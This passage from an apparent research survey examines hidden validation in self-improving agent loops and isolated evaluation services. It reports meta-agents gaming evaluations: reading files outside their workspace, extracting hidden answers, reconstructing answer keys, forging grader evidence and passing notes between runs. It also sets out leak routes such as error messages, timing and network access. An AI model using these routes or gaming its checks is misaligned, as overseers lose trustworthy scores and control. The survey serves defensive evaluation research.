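These results don't establish what hiding the private data contributed, because the data were hidden in every run. There was no comparison run, with the same starting agent and budget, in which the outer loop could read them. The gains on outside benchmarks show that the whole arrangement can produce better agents, but those gains could have come entirely from the reviewer's reading of logs.

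The closest available comparison is a count of how often the private grade and the public signal disagreed. About a quarter of the rewrites that the loop graded and rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public signal. A loop that used only the public signal would have accepted them, so the private grade clearly changed the course of the search. But the count doesn't show that these rewrites were overfitted, because noise alone could produce as many disagreements. The incumbent holds its place partly because its private grade was lucky, while its public score was not selected in the same way. A rewrite of equal quality would therefore beat the incumbent on the public signal about half the time and usually lose on the private grade.

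Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, did compare an agent with and without hidden evaluation. Their agent, built at Meta, does the same kind of work as the inner agent, searching for good solutions to Kaggle competitions, but it doesn't rewrite itself. They split each competition's labelled data once, before the search began. The agent could train on 80 percent. An outside program scored each candidate on another 10 percent and returned only the score, and they used the last 10 percent only to choose the final submission. In the other arm, agents made their own splits, ran their own validation and reported their own scores.

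On 30 competitions, the agent with hidden evaluation reached an average percentile rank of 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. Without hidden evaluation, it reached 56.8 and 56.3, so two more days of search did not improve its rank. The effect is large, with standard errors of about four points. But the second arm differed in three ways at once: the labels were visible, the split could change from one candidate to the next, and the agent did its own scoring.

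Hambardzumyan and colleagues think the hiding was not the main factor. They compared choosing the final submission by its score on the 10 percent that had guided the search with choosing it by its score on an untouched 10 percent. If the search had overfitted the first set, choosing by it should have given worse results over time. Both methods did almost equally well and kept improving. The researchers conclude that the declines reported for earlier agents came from evaluation noise, caused by lucky splits and by bugs such as one that gave perfect validation scores whatever the data.

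For AIDE², this would mean that much of the benefit came from having one outside program score every version on the same data, and less from keeping the data secret. The patch to the scoring script fits this, since the problem there was that a version could influence the scoring. However, the agents in the overfitting test could not see the labels, so the result shows only that returning scores did little harm, not how the same agents would behave if they could see the labels.

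*SpecBench* comes closer to that condition, since its visible tests are fixed and the agents can read them. Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests but scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones, whichever search method drove it. Part of this gap is not gaming, because the hidden tests combine features and are harder. Even the genuine C compiler scored 10 points lower on them. When Zhao and colleagues also made combined tests visible, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. They classed only a small share of the failures as deliberate exploits, and far more came from features that worked alone but broke together.

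A direct test would rerun AIDE² with the private files readable and everything else unchanged, then compare the two final agents on the outside benchmarks. This would be expensive, because each run takes eight days and the test would need enough repeats to separate a real difference from noise. Weco already considers the further runs needed to settle its ignition test prohibitively expensive.

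## Meta-Harness with a hidden validation set: a direct test of the safeguard

Meta-Harness, the system that Lee and colleagues published in March 2026, finishes a search in a few hours, much faster than AIDE², so researchers can repeat it many times under different conditions. In October 2026, Ding and colleagues added a hidden selection set to it and ran it in 16 settings. On average, selecting harnesses by their hidden score gave better results than selecting them by their search score, but the benefit was about eight points on two benchmarks and close to zero on the other two.

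### How Meta-Harness searches

The meta-agent in Meta-Harness is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. Each harness is a single Python program around a fixed language model. Every existing harness has its own directory with its source code, scores and run records, and the meta-agent explores these directories with shell commands before it writes new harnesses. A separate program runs the new harnesses on the search set and saves the results. A typical search produces about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds.

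Lee and colleagues let the meta-agent decide which earlier harness to build on and which records to read, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents by formula. In one ten-round search, the meta-agent read a median of 82 files per round, about two fifths of them source code and two fifths run records.

That search used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, and its log includes an example of how the records helped. The first two rewrites fixed plausible bugs, but each lowered the pass rate by about six points. In the third round, the meta-agent noticed that both rewrites had also changed the prompt to tell the task agent to clean up after itself, and it suspected that the task agent was deleting things it still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept the bug fixes, and the pass rate fell by only 1.1 points. After three more failures, it left the control flow alone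 and added one step that lists the installed languages, tools and files before the task agent starts. That change produced the best harness of the search. From the scores alone, the meta-agent would have learned only that six rewrites in a row had made the harness worse.

Lee and colleagues used no selection set and chose harnesses by their search scores. In two of their three domains, they then tested the chosen harnesses on held-out tasks, with good results. On 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems, one evolved harness raised average accuracy by 4.7 points across five models, four of which the search had not used.

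On Terminal-Bench 2, Lee and colleagues searched and reported results on the same 89 tasks, arguing that a split would have weakened the search signal too much. The evolved harness passed 76.4 percent of the tasks, and one of the hand-built harnesses it started from passed 74.7 percent. Selection bias could easily produce that difference of about one and a half tasks. They did read the code and search it automatically for text specific to particular tasks. Some other systems reject edits containing such text as part of the loop.

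### Adding a hidden selection score

In Ding and colleagues' version, the meta-agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and could read everything about the search tasks. For the selection tasks, it saw only one mean score per harness. After each search, the researchers kept the harness with the best search score and the one with the best selection score, and ran both on a final test set.

Both harnesses come from the same search, so the experiment measures how useful the hidden score is for choosing among finished harnesses. It can't show the effect of hiding the selection tasks, because the meta-agent could not read them in any run.

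A setting pairs a benchmark with the model that attempts its tasks. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, such as heating a tomato and putting it on a table. SWE-bench Verified is a checked subset of SWE-bench, and LiveMath is the multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. CREATE tests creative association by asking for many varied answers. Its score, in units of "creative utility", rises with the number of good, distinct answers and has no upper limit.

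| Benchmark | Settings | Search tasks | Selection tasks | Final test tasks | Change from choosing by the hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 5 | 50 | 36 | 120 | +8.0 points |
| LiveMath | 5 | 35 | 18 | 124 | +0.8 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 | 48 | 24 | 50 | +8.5 points |
| CREATE | 2 | 120 | 80 | 561 | −0.4 units |

The last column is the difference in mean final test score between the harness with the best selection score and the one with the best search score.

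Selecting by the hidden score gave the better harness in 10 settings and the worse one in 6. Sixteen coin flips give ten or more heads almost a quarter of the time, so this count is weak evidence. The sizes of the gains are more convincing. The average gain was about 5.6 points over the 14 settings scored in percent. The gain was about four tasks out of 50 on SWE-bench Verified and one question out of 124 on LiveMath. The loss on CREATE is tiny compared with the 7.5 and 37.9 units the two searches had gained on their search sets.

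The hidden score was noisy because the selection sets were small. On LiveMath's 18 selection questions, one more correct answer raises the score by 5.6 points, and a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 12 points. With so few questions, many harnesses in a search will tie or differ only by luck.

Ding and colleagues also compared the final-test gain of the harness with the best selection score to the search-set gain of the harness with the best search score. The final-test gain was smaller in 14 of the 16 settings, and they conclude that selecting by a hidden score does not reliably prevent overfitting. Some of this shortfall would appear even with perfect selection, because picking the top search score inflates the search gain and because parts of the final test are harder. On ALFWorld, 95 of the 120 test games involve a type of chore or a room that the search set lacks, and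 most of CREATE's test items use kinds of relation absent from its search set.

Selection by hidden score is also limited to harnesses that the meta-agent wrote while reading the search tasks. If every good candidate contains the same shortcut, choosing among them won't remove it.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

The hidden-score experiment is one part of Ding and colleagues' work. Their main aim was to find out where the gains from rewriting harnesses come from. An evolved harness may score higher because it has a better design, but it may also just use more computing per task or exploit quirks of the benchmark. To separate these causes, they compare the starting and evolved harnesses with two more:

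- The scaled starting harness is the original harness with as much computing as the evolved one uses. If the evolved harness calls the model ten times as often, the starting harness might attempt each task ten times and take a majority vote.
- The neutralised harness is the evolved harness with its shortcuts switched off and everything else left in place.

If S is the mean reward on the search set, the three parts of the gain are:

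- Overfitting: O = S(evolved) − S(neutralised)
- Extra computing: T = S(scaled start) − S(start)
- Remainder: G = S(neutralised) − S(scaled start)

The parts add up to the whole gain, S(evolved) − S(start). An analysis agent reads the code and run records, then proposes how to match compute and which rules to switch off. A person reviews both proposals. If a statistical test can't distinguish the gain from noise, the researchers don't divide it up.

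The harness that warned the task agent about long patches raised Qwen3-4B's score on the 48 search tasks by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks. Switching off the warning lost three of them. The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the starting harness, so the researchers gave the starting harness three attempts per task instead of two, and it solved three more tasks. The remaining seven tasks came from other changes, such as a message telling the task agent that its last command had not modified any file. Overfitting therefore accounts for 23 percent of the gain, extra computing for 23 percent, and the other changes for 54 percent.

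Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 settings, including nine that used two other systems for rewriting harnesses. The gain was statistically significant in 21 of them. On average, overfitting accounted for 54 percent of the gain and extra computing for 14 percent, leaving 32 percent for everything else.

The analysis agent can switch off only the shortcuts it notices and can separate from the rest of the code, so O is a minimum and G is a maximum. G also includes luck. On SWE-bench Verified, two evolved harnesses solved four and six more search tasks than the starting harness. The analysis found no shortcuts or useful extra computing in either, so the whole gain was counted as G. Both harnesses then did worse than the starting harness on the final test. Each search had probably kept the luckiest of many similar harnesses.

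A hidden score can catch this kind of failure, because luck on 48 search tasks doesn't carry over to 24 other tasks. SWE-bench Verified is also where choosing by the hidden score helped most, although detected shortcuts made up only about 6 percent of the gain there on average. On LiveMath they made up 78 percent of the gain, and the hidden score helped by one question.

### Shortcuts that work on every split

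LiveMath's selection, search and test questions share an answer option that is correct whenever it appears. With its evolved harness, Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model, correctly answered all 53 test questions that had this option but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score of 60 percent would give the misleading impression that it had become quite good at research-level mathematics.

On LiveMath, randomly splitting one pool of questions gave every set the same quirk, though random splits are normally good practice because they make the hidden questions representative of the rest. If the option is about as common among the 18 selection questions as in the other two sets, the shortcut works on 8 to 11 of them, and a harness that uses it will beat nearly any harness that doesn't. Removing the option from the selection questions, or writing them by a different method, would expose the shortcut.

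Extra compute also raises the score on every split. On CREATE, the meta-agent wrote a harness that calls the model 20 times per item with different prompts and pools the answers. Giving the starting harness a matching amount of compute recovered 49 percent of the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Qwen3.6-35B, the starting harness with matching compute beat the evolved one. The hidden score counts such gains as improvements, which they are for a user willing to pay for 20 calls per question. But they are weak evidence of a better harness design, and the user could have had much of the benefit without any search. AIDE² avoids this confusion by giving every version the same budget.

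### What the meta-agent may already know

On ALFWorld, Ding and colleagues attributed 98 percent of Meta-Harness's gains to overfitting. For the two smallest models, the meta-agent wrote harnesses that never call the model. One grew from 66 lines of code to 503. It identifies the chore by matching fixed text patterns, looks up the object's likely location in a table of 47 objects, goes there, uses the right appliance and puts the object down. It won every search game and 93.3 percent of the 120 test games.

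Ding and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making the test games different. The search set contained games about moving, cleaning and heating objects in kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms. The test set added bedrooms and three new kinds of chore, including cooling an object. Yet the controller has a rule to use the fridge for cooling.

They attribute this to the meta-agent's prior knowledge. ALFWorld dates from 2021 and is well known, so Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned its objects and rules in training and written them into the harness. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and some of the rules have more ordinary explanations. The meta-agent could have guessed that a fridge cools things without knowing ALFWorld, and it may have seen the relevant command in a run record. Running the same search on a private version of the simulator, with renamed objects and changed rules,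 would help settle the question.

If the explanation is right, hiding the selection games is less effective than it seems, because the meta-agent already learned a good deal about them in training. Access controls can't remove that knowledge, so avoiding the problem would require new or private tasks.

Whether the controller counts as overfitting is debatable. It is an excellent program for playing ALFWorld and costs almost nothing to run, but it is useless as a harness for making a small model more capable because it doesn't use the model. Its score is the same whichever purpose someone has in mind.

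Prior knowledge may also help to explain why the hidden score still improved the ALFWorld results by eight points. All five searches produced a harness that won every search game, after which the search score could not rank candidates any further. The 36 selection games covered all six kinds of chore, so they could still distinguish a controller with rules for three kinds from one with rules for six. The hidden score would then have favoured controllers with the most complete knowledge of the simulator, which also do best on the test.

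Lee and colleagues had argued that harnesses written as code resist overfitting because coding models tend to write coherent algorithms, and that brittle hard-coded rules are easy to see. The ALFWorld controller is a coherent algorithm, but it still fits only one benchmark. They are right that the overfitting is easy to see in this case, unlike in the warning about long patches, because the program never calls the model.

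### Held-out tests of other searches

Lee and colleagues did not split Terminal-Bench 2, but in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split its successor, Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks. They used 45 tasks for the search, 10 for selection and 34 for the final test. They ran Agentic Harness Engineering, which edits prompts, tools, skills and memory over repeated rounds. It normally includes an agent that looks outside for harnesses already tuned to the benchmark, but they switched this agent off so that any gain would have to come from the search itself.

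The evolved harness did no better than the starting harness on the test tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 63.3 to 64.5 percent, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4 to 53.0. One test task is worth 2.9 points, so every change was smaller than half a task.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues see a strong tendency to overfit the search tasks, but their numbers support a weaker conclusion. When the same system searched and reported results on all 89 tasks, with the tests available as feedback, the average pass rate rose only from 67.6 to 69.7 percent, so there was little gain that could fail to carry over to other tasks. Selection was also close to random, because a score of about 63 percent on ten tasks has a standard error of 15 points and the system was choosing among only a handful of harnesses. By comparison, AIDE², whose gains did carry over to outside benchmarks, tried 99 rewrites.

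The researchers suggest that Terminal-Bench may leave a harness little to improve. The models already pass most of the tasks with a plain shell tool, and the model itself may cause many of the remaining failures. They found larger effects on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, where letting Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its harness while it played each game raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5. But that experiment adapts a separate harness to each game, so it does not test whether a harness transfers to new tasks.

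Meta-Harness has produced large gains on held-out tasks when run with a selection set. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, reran it and chose each harness by its validation score. On LawBench, where a model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, the chosen harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on test tasks by 25 points. GPT-OSS-20B then scored 16 points higher than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did with the starting harness.

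They then gave each system 64 attempts per task and counted the tasks it solved at least once. The smaller model solved 53 percent with the starting harness and 56 percent with the evolved one, and the larger model solved 60 percent. The evolved harness mostly made the smaller model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. With it, the model solved 49 of the original 53 tasks and seven new ones.

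A mean selection score rewards reliability but does not show whether the agent can now solve new kinds of problem. In one of Kim and colleagues' searches, on questions that require combining facts from several documents, the harness with the highest mean accuracy was not the one that solved the most questions in 128 attempts. They also tested the text-classification harness on three datasets outside the search, and with 64 attempts it solved fewer tasks than the starting harness on all three.

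Some of the gains carried over to new problems. One question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The starting harness repeated the original question as its second search query and never found the article about the producer, George Litto. The evolved harness used the results of the first search to write the second query. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. This is a general improvement in how to look things up, the kind of rewrite a selection score ought to reward.

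### Showing and hiding the same questions

None of these experiments varies what the meta-agent can read about the selection tasks, but Lin and colleagues did so in their comparison on video questions. They found more overfitting when the meta-agent had more access. The effect on the harnesses that a user would end up with was smaller. Each condition had nine runs, each producing one winning harness. These winners averaged 66.5 percent on held-out questions when the meta-agent saw only results and counts, and 65.7 percent when it could also read the questions and see the video frames, with overlapping confidence intervals.

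The difference was clearer on the smallest selection set, which had 446 questions. The winners' selection scores were almost the same, at 71.2 percent with hidden contents and 71.0 percent with visible contents, but their held-out scores were 66.9 and 65.4 percent. The hidden-contents winner still led by 1.6 points (confidence interval 0.1 to 3.3) on questions about videos that were not in the selection set. The full-access winner scored lower on held-out questions even though its meta-agent had written instructions against overfitting.

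Surprisingly, hiding the task contents did not hurt performance in this experiment. Lin and colleagues' baseline loop has no separate search set, so it uses the same questions to guide the design and to choose the winner. With the least access, the meta-agent never read a question, yet its harnesses did at least as well on new questions. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite in their text classification experiments, where withholding the run records greatly hurt performance.

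The two results may not conflict. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the search set, so some of the advantage from reading the records could be overfitting. Lin and colleagues' meta-agent also used a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and even with the least access it received more than a mean score. The kind of task may matter too, since choosing frames from a video may depend on general principles, while classifying legal cases and chemical reactions may require seeing examples.

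The condition with hidden contents falls short of the strict safeguard because the meta-agent saw the answer letter that each harness gave to each question and whether it was right. It could therefore work out the answer to any question that some harness had answered correctly. In one run on another benchmark, a meta-agent reconstructed 402 of 450 answers this way. It could not use them, because an automatic check rejected any harness that referred to question identifiers, scrambled the question text into a code or contained a large lookup table. These runs therefore relied partly on the code check for protection that a single mean score is supposed to provide. Lin and colleagues did not test a condition that returned only the mean, so the comparison doesn't show whether reducing the feedback that far would improve the harnesses further or start to slow the search.

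*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) also tested hidden validation, for agents that build machine learning models. The harness prepared one fixed validation split and hid the answers from the agent. Normally, the agent's separate attempts could use differently designed validation sets, so this change also standardised the scoring, and the test can't separate that effect from the effect of hiding the answers. AIRA2's comparison had the same problem.

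Lin and colleagues kept most of their experiments cleaner than that, but they had to discard two runs in a related study of how many parts of a harness the meta-agent should be free to edit. In those runs, the meta-agent had opened files outside its workspace and obtained information that the experiment was meant to withhold.

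## The Meta-Agent Challenge: keeping the evaluation service apart from the agent

Lin and colleagues' two discarded runs suggest that a meta-agent may not stay inside its workspace unless the system around it enforces the boundary. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a system that enforces this boundary and reports what happened when agents tried to get around it.

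The Meta-Agent Challenge, a benchmark released in June 2026, gives a coding agent such as Claude Code (the meta-agent) 12 or 24 hours to write a second agent (the task agent) that solves exam questions, programming problems or software tasks. The meta-agent never rewrites itself, but it improves the task agent over many rounds of scoring. Like a self-modifying agent, it has to learn how well each version works without getting access to the tasks.

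### Two containers

Lu and colleagues run each trial in two containers, which are isolated environments with separate filesystems. The agent container holds the meta-agent's workspace, the interface its program must follow and a small library for calling a language model. The evaluation container holds the problems, the correct answers and an evaluation service. The meta-agent submits its program to this service over the network, and the service runs it on the problems, grades the answers and returns the results.

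Each of the five domains has a development split for use while the meta-agent works and a test split for the end.

| Domain | Development split | Test split |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 60 AIME problems from 2022–2023 | 60 AIME problems from 2024–2025 |
| Graduate-level science | 591 questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 198 questions from GPQA Diamond |
| Competitive programming | 732 LiveCodeBench problems | 323 LiveCodeBench problems |
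| Software repair | 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 250 more, with few repositories in common |
| Command-line work | Terminal Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |

The meta-agent uses the development results to design its program and to choose which version to submit, so the development split, whose contents are hidden, is both a search set and a selection set. The test split is the final test set. In four of the five domains, the two splits come from different years, different benchmarks or mostly different repositories. Memorising a development answer doesn't help on the test split, and separating the splits this way would also expose many benchmark-wide quirks, such as LiveMath's telltale answer option.

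The service scores the test split only with a secret key. The key is in the verifier, the script that runs the final test, and the system copies the verifier into the agent container only after the development time runs out.

Late delivery works only if nothing the meta-agent started is still running when the key arrives. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models build agents for business tasks, halts the builder's container before starting the evaluation environment. Otherwise a leftover background process could reach the new environment at an address it already had. *RecreationWorld* (2026) describes a similar handover that ends the agent's processes, freezes its files and voids the run if an isolation check fails.

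In a self-modifying loop, the agent goes back to designing after every score on the hidden tasks, so delivering the tasks and the key late isn't enough. Both have to stay out of its reach for the whole run.

Lu and colleagues also had to control which language model the task agent uses, because a program that secretly called a stronger model would score higher without being better designed. The task agent uses Qwen3-8B in the first three domains and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other two. A proxy in the evaluation container handles the model calls, enforces a quota and logs usage. A scanner also searches the workspace's Python files for forbidden imports and connections.

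The evaluation container separates the answers from the meta-agent but not from the code it submits, which runs inside that container. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a framework that also separates the answers from the submitted code. The code runs in a fresh environment that receives only a test's inputs, and a trusted program elsewhere compares the outputs with the expected answers.

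Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and another coding benchmark to this design. Of 429 attacks written to tamper with the grading, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none. However, the researchers admitted a conversion only after it had rejected its attacks, so a separate campaign is better evidence. In that campaign, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 307 attempts to pass without solving the task, and 64 succeeded. None of the 64 used a flaw in SplitBench, and 47 exploited overly weak tests in the original tasks.

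Terminal-Bench 2.0 is also the test split Lu and colleagues use for command-line work. A task agent running it could in principle forge the evidence the grader reads, as node 114 did in the Darwin Gödel Machine, however well the service hides its answers.

### What the service sends back

In the mathematics domain, the service returns whether the run succeeded, the accuracy in percent, the number of correct answers, the number of problems, and whether each answer was correct. A scalar service would return only the accuracy. By the count used earlier, the list of results for 60 problems can carry 60 bits, while the accuracy can carry about six.

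The difference is easy to see with AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a meta-agent submitted a program that answers 204 to every problem, it could tell from the accuracy how many problems have that answer, and from the list which ones. With a thousand such programs, one for each possible answer, it could recover the whole answer key from the lists. The programs would use almost no compute because they never call the language model. From the accuracies alone, the meta-agent would learn only how often each answer occurs. Lu and colleagues list this kind of guessing among the violations their audit looks for.

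The service also lets the meta-agent request a score on only the first N problems, to speed up testing. Even if the service returned only a mean, the meta-agent could score the same program on the first ten problems and then on the first eleven. The change in the number correct would show whether the eleventh answer was right, provided the program answered the same way both times. To hide individual results, a service that returns only a mean must also keep the set of problems fixed.

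This matters little for Lu and colleagues, because the final score comes from other problems. But if a self-improvement loop chose which versions to keep by their scores on these same problems, access to the answer key would make the scores meaningless. *OpenSkill* (2026) describes a much stricter arrangement, in which a verifier that writes its own tests receives a single pass-or-fail bit from the real ones.

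Lu and colleagues compared six features of each run with its final score and found that the number of evaluation calls predicted little. Runs with longer gaps between calls and a longer total time scored higher. This is only a correlation, and stronger models may just take more time, but it suggests that a service could limit the number of scores it returns without making the final programs much worse.

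### Seven violations in eight trials

To test their defences, Lu and colleagues first told models to attack the benchmark, and the models refused almost every time. They then withheld the credential that the task agent needs to call its language model, so the meta-agent could not do the job as intended. Seven of eight such trials ended in clear policy violations. In the remaining trial, the meta-agent still produced a valid program. GPT-5.3-Codex also extracted hidden development answers during an ordinary run.

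After each trial, an auditing agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the submitted code, the meta-agent's session log, the evaluation logs and the score. It looks for hard-coded answers, repeated guesses at one problem, calls to other models, file reads from forbidden paths, and scores too high for the code that produced them. It then returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or cheating.

The auditor agreed with a human annotator on all eight trials. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an auditor that always reported a violation would have agreed on seven. An auditor that agrees with people 70 percent of the time would agree on all eight about once in 17 attempts. With only one clean trial, the test provides almost no information about false alarms.

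In the main experiments, the auditor flagged five of 117 runs, and Lu and colleagues report that none of the five raised its test score. Consistent with this, three of the flagged runs were by GPT-5.3-Codex, and each scored below that model's other two runs in the same domain. The isolation seems to have held against the attempts the auditor noticed, but five is a minimum because the auditor may have missed others.

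An audit can find only what the system recorded. *BenchShield* (2026) points out that agent transcripts leave out which folders a container could see, how the reward came about, and which logs and feedback the system released. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) describes fuller logging that includes file changes, timing and the visibility rules in force, so that researchers can trace a score back to its run. Sensitive checks also take people time. Srivastava and colleagues searched everything their agents could see for signs of leaked material and got 348 hits. A person read them all and found no real leak. Agents had often used the phrase "ground truth" for test cases they had made up.

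Late audits are a bigger problem for a self-modifying agent. Lu and colleagues can mark a bad run and move on, but in a self-modifying loop, a version that gained its score through a leak may have dozens of descendants by the time an audit finds it. Researchers running such a loop would have to audit each version before the system accepts it, or record ancestry in the archive so that they could remove the whole branch.

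Newer models may make fewer attempts. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives reward hacking rates from the security company Gray Swan of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates on another benchmark, CheatBench, of 11 percent for Opus 5.5, 75 percent for Gemini and 78 percent for Grok. Even the lowest rate would matter in a long loop. If each of 100 rewrites had an independent 0.8 percent chance of containing a hack, the chance of at least one would be 55 percent, and selection would favour any hack that worked.

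### Scores in mid-2026

Lu and colleagues tested 39 combinations of model and domain, with three runs each. The table shows the mean test accuracy (%) and standard deviation across the three runs for the human baseline and the best meta-agent in each domain. For software repair and command-line work, the baseline is Terminus-2, a human-built agent. For the first three domains, it appears to be a minimal agent with standard prompting.

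| Domain | Human baseline | Best meta-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73.3 ± 2.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 78.3 ± 1.7 |
| Science | 59.7 ± 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6: 57.2 ± 4.9 |
| Competitive programming | 55.5 ± 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6: 55.7 ± 4.3 |
| Software repair | 63.7 ± 3.0 | Claude Opus 4.7: 60.9 ± 6.4 |
| Command-line work | 32.6 ± 1.9 | Claude Opus 4.7: 39.3 ± 3.4 |

Only five combinations beat the baseline. Three are in the table, and the other two are Claude Opus 4.6 on mathematics (74.4 ± 5.4) and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the only open-weight model among the five, on command-line work (34.5 ± 2.8). Opus 4.7's lead on command-line work is the most convincing, because its worst run beat the baseline's best. Opus 4.6's two leads are well within the noise.

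The same model often did well in one run and badly in the next. Kimi-K2.5 scored 31.7, 70.0 and 3.3 percent on mathematics, and GPT-5.4 averaged 24.5 ± 22.6 on software repair. The standard deviation was above 10 points in a third of the combinations, while the largest for a human baseline was 5.3. The comparison is a little unfair, since each baseline is one fixed program run three times, while each meta-agent run starts a new design from scratch. But a self-improvement loop also starts from scratch each time, so measuring a safeguard's effect on the result will take many more than three runs.

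### Five routes out of a hidden run

The Meta-Agent Challenge runs its test split once, but a self-modifying agent goes through many hidden runs. A secure service for such an agent has to close at least five routes.

| Route | Evidence | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| Run records | Documented | Store them where the meta-agent cannot read them |
| Error messages | Documented | Return one fixed failure signal, or count a crash as a wrong answer |
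| Files and memory written during a run | Partly documented | Use a fresh workspace for each run and destroy it afterwards |
| Timing and cost figures | Inferred | Fix the budget and do not report usage |
| Network access | Documented | Cut it off, or allow only a short list of destinations |

The record of a run on a selection task contains the task, and the folder that holds the records can also leak information. Srivastava and colleagues give the builder access to its own log files one by one, because the name of another file in the folder would reveal that the business user it interviews is a simulation. Hiding run records probably hurts diagnosis more than closing any other route, as Lee and colleagues' classification experiments suggest. Letting the agent read records from a separate search set makes up for much of the loss, but doesn't help it diagnose failures that occur only on the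 selection tasks.

**Error messages.** Lu and colleagues document that error messages can leak hidden questions. A message can quote whatever the program was handling when it failed, so even an accidental crash may print part of a question. SplitBench treats a crash, a timeout or a malformed reply as an ordinary wrong answer, so the meta-agent cannot tell a version with a missing bracket from one that reasons badly. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, several programs scored zero because they reached the time limit without having saved partial answers. A line of error text would have shown this, but the score alone would not. Running each version on the search tasks first, with full error messages, should catch most such faults with little compute.

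In one Terminal-Bench task, Houlamy and colleagues found that the first half of the test could replace a program that the second half then ran. They also describe an incident at OpenAI in which agents used the shared credentials of a package server to pass notes between runs. Neither case involved saving selection tasks for a later design stage to read, so the possibility of doing that is an inference, though a small one. *Relic* (2026) describes one way to close this route, a single-use workspace without network access, whose files the evaluator fingerprints before and after the run. The drawback is that an agent designed to learn from one task to the next starts every hidden task with the memory it had when the evaluator froze it. Its score will be too low, and the evaluator won't be able to tell from the score that memory was the reason.

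**Timing and cost.** A version of the agent could run longer on tasks that contain a certain word, so the reported time would reveal something about the hidden tasks. A total time between 0 and 3,600 seconds, reported to the nearest second, can carry almost 12 bits, compared with about 6.7 for the mean score on 100 pass/fail tasks. Houlamy and colleagues exclude leaks through hardware timing from what SplitBench defends against. This route is plausible, but there is no documented case of a self-modifying agent using it. Withholding time and cost on the hidden tasks would close it, but the agent then couldn't see there that a version is slow or expensive, and a slow version that runs out of time would look like a bad one. The agent can still see time and cost on the search tasks, so the loss is small unless the hidden tasks are much longer.

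Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how benchmark answers spread to the public web through papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model can find them with an ordinary search. Written bans reduce cheating but do not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that explicit prohibitions with a threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Under the strictest prompt, some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure.

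Technical bans can fail too. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a supposedly isolated test environment that could reach the internet. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) states that its runs hide the benchmark files but do not block the network. Even an allowed destination can leak information, as the notes on the package server show.

Without the network, an agent that normally searches the web or installs packages will fail some tasks it could otherwise solve, and you can't tell from its score that the block was the cause. Some tasks also have to be excluded. Houlamy and colleagues left out 22 of their 202 tasks, 14 of them because SplitBench by design cannot judge them, for instance when the result is a running server or has to meet a speed target.

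A service that closes all five routes returns very little information. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a competition close to this extreme, in which a team submits a coding agent once a day and sees what share of 58 hidden tasks the agent solved. The score varies by about 1.5 tasks from run to run, so the difference between two versions varies by about 2.1 tasks. A new version has to solve about four more tasks than the old one, a gain of 7 percentage points, before one day's score clearly shows a difference. Most useful edits to an agent improve the score by less than that.

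Returning no hidden score is worse. Builders in *AppSci-Bench* had to write their own tests to improve against. Across 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, the builder's own grade rose by an average of 16.9 points and the held-out score by 3.2. In six of 24 improvement steps, the builder's own grade rose but the held-out score did not change. The self-written tests were also small, with a median of 7.5 cases across all models, and easy, with 65 percent of builds reaching a near-perfect grade.

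## Vestrum, Self-Harness and RSEA: acceptance rules that reveal less

A self-improvement loop can use scores on held-out tasks to decide whether to keep a change and to show the meta-agent how well the change worked. Only the decision needs held-out tasks, because the meta-agent can learn from other tasks. Vestrum, Self-Harness and RSEA, three systems from 2026, use held-out results mainly for that decision.

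### Validation seeds that expire

*Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass et al., 2026) improves an existing harness by changing individual components and leaving the rest alone. One of its starting points is General Agentic Memory (GAM), a published memory system for agents, which it tests on UltraHorizon. In this benchmark, an agent has to work out the rules of a simulated environment over a long series of interactions, and each episode earns a score from 0 to 100. A random seed determines each episode, so new seeds can provide new episodes whenever they are needed.

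Each round of the search on UltraHorizon goes through these steps:

1. A language model reads the full records of the development episodes, describes the failures that recur, and proposes changes.
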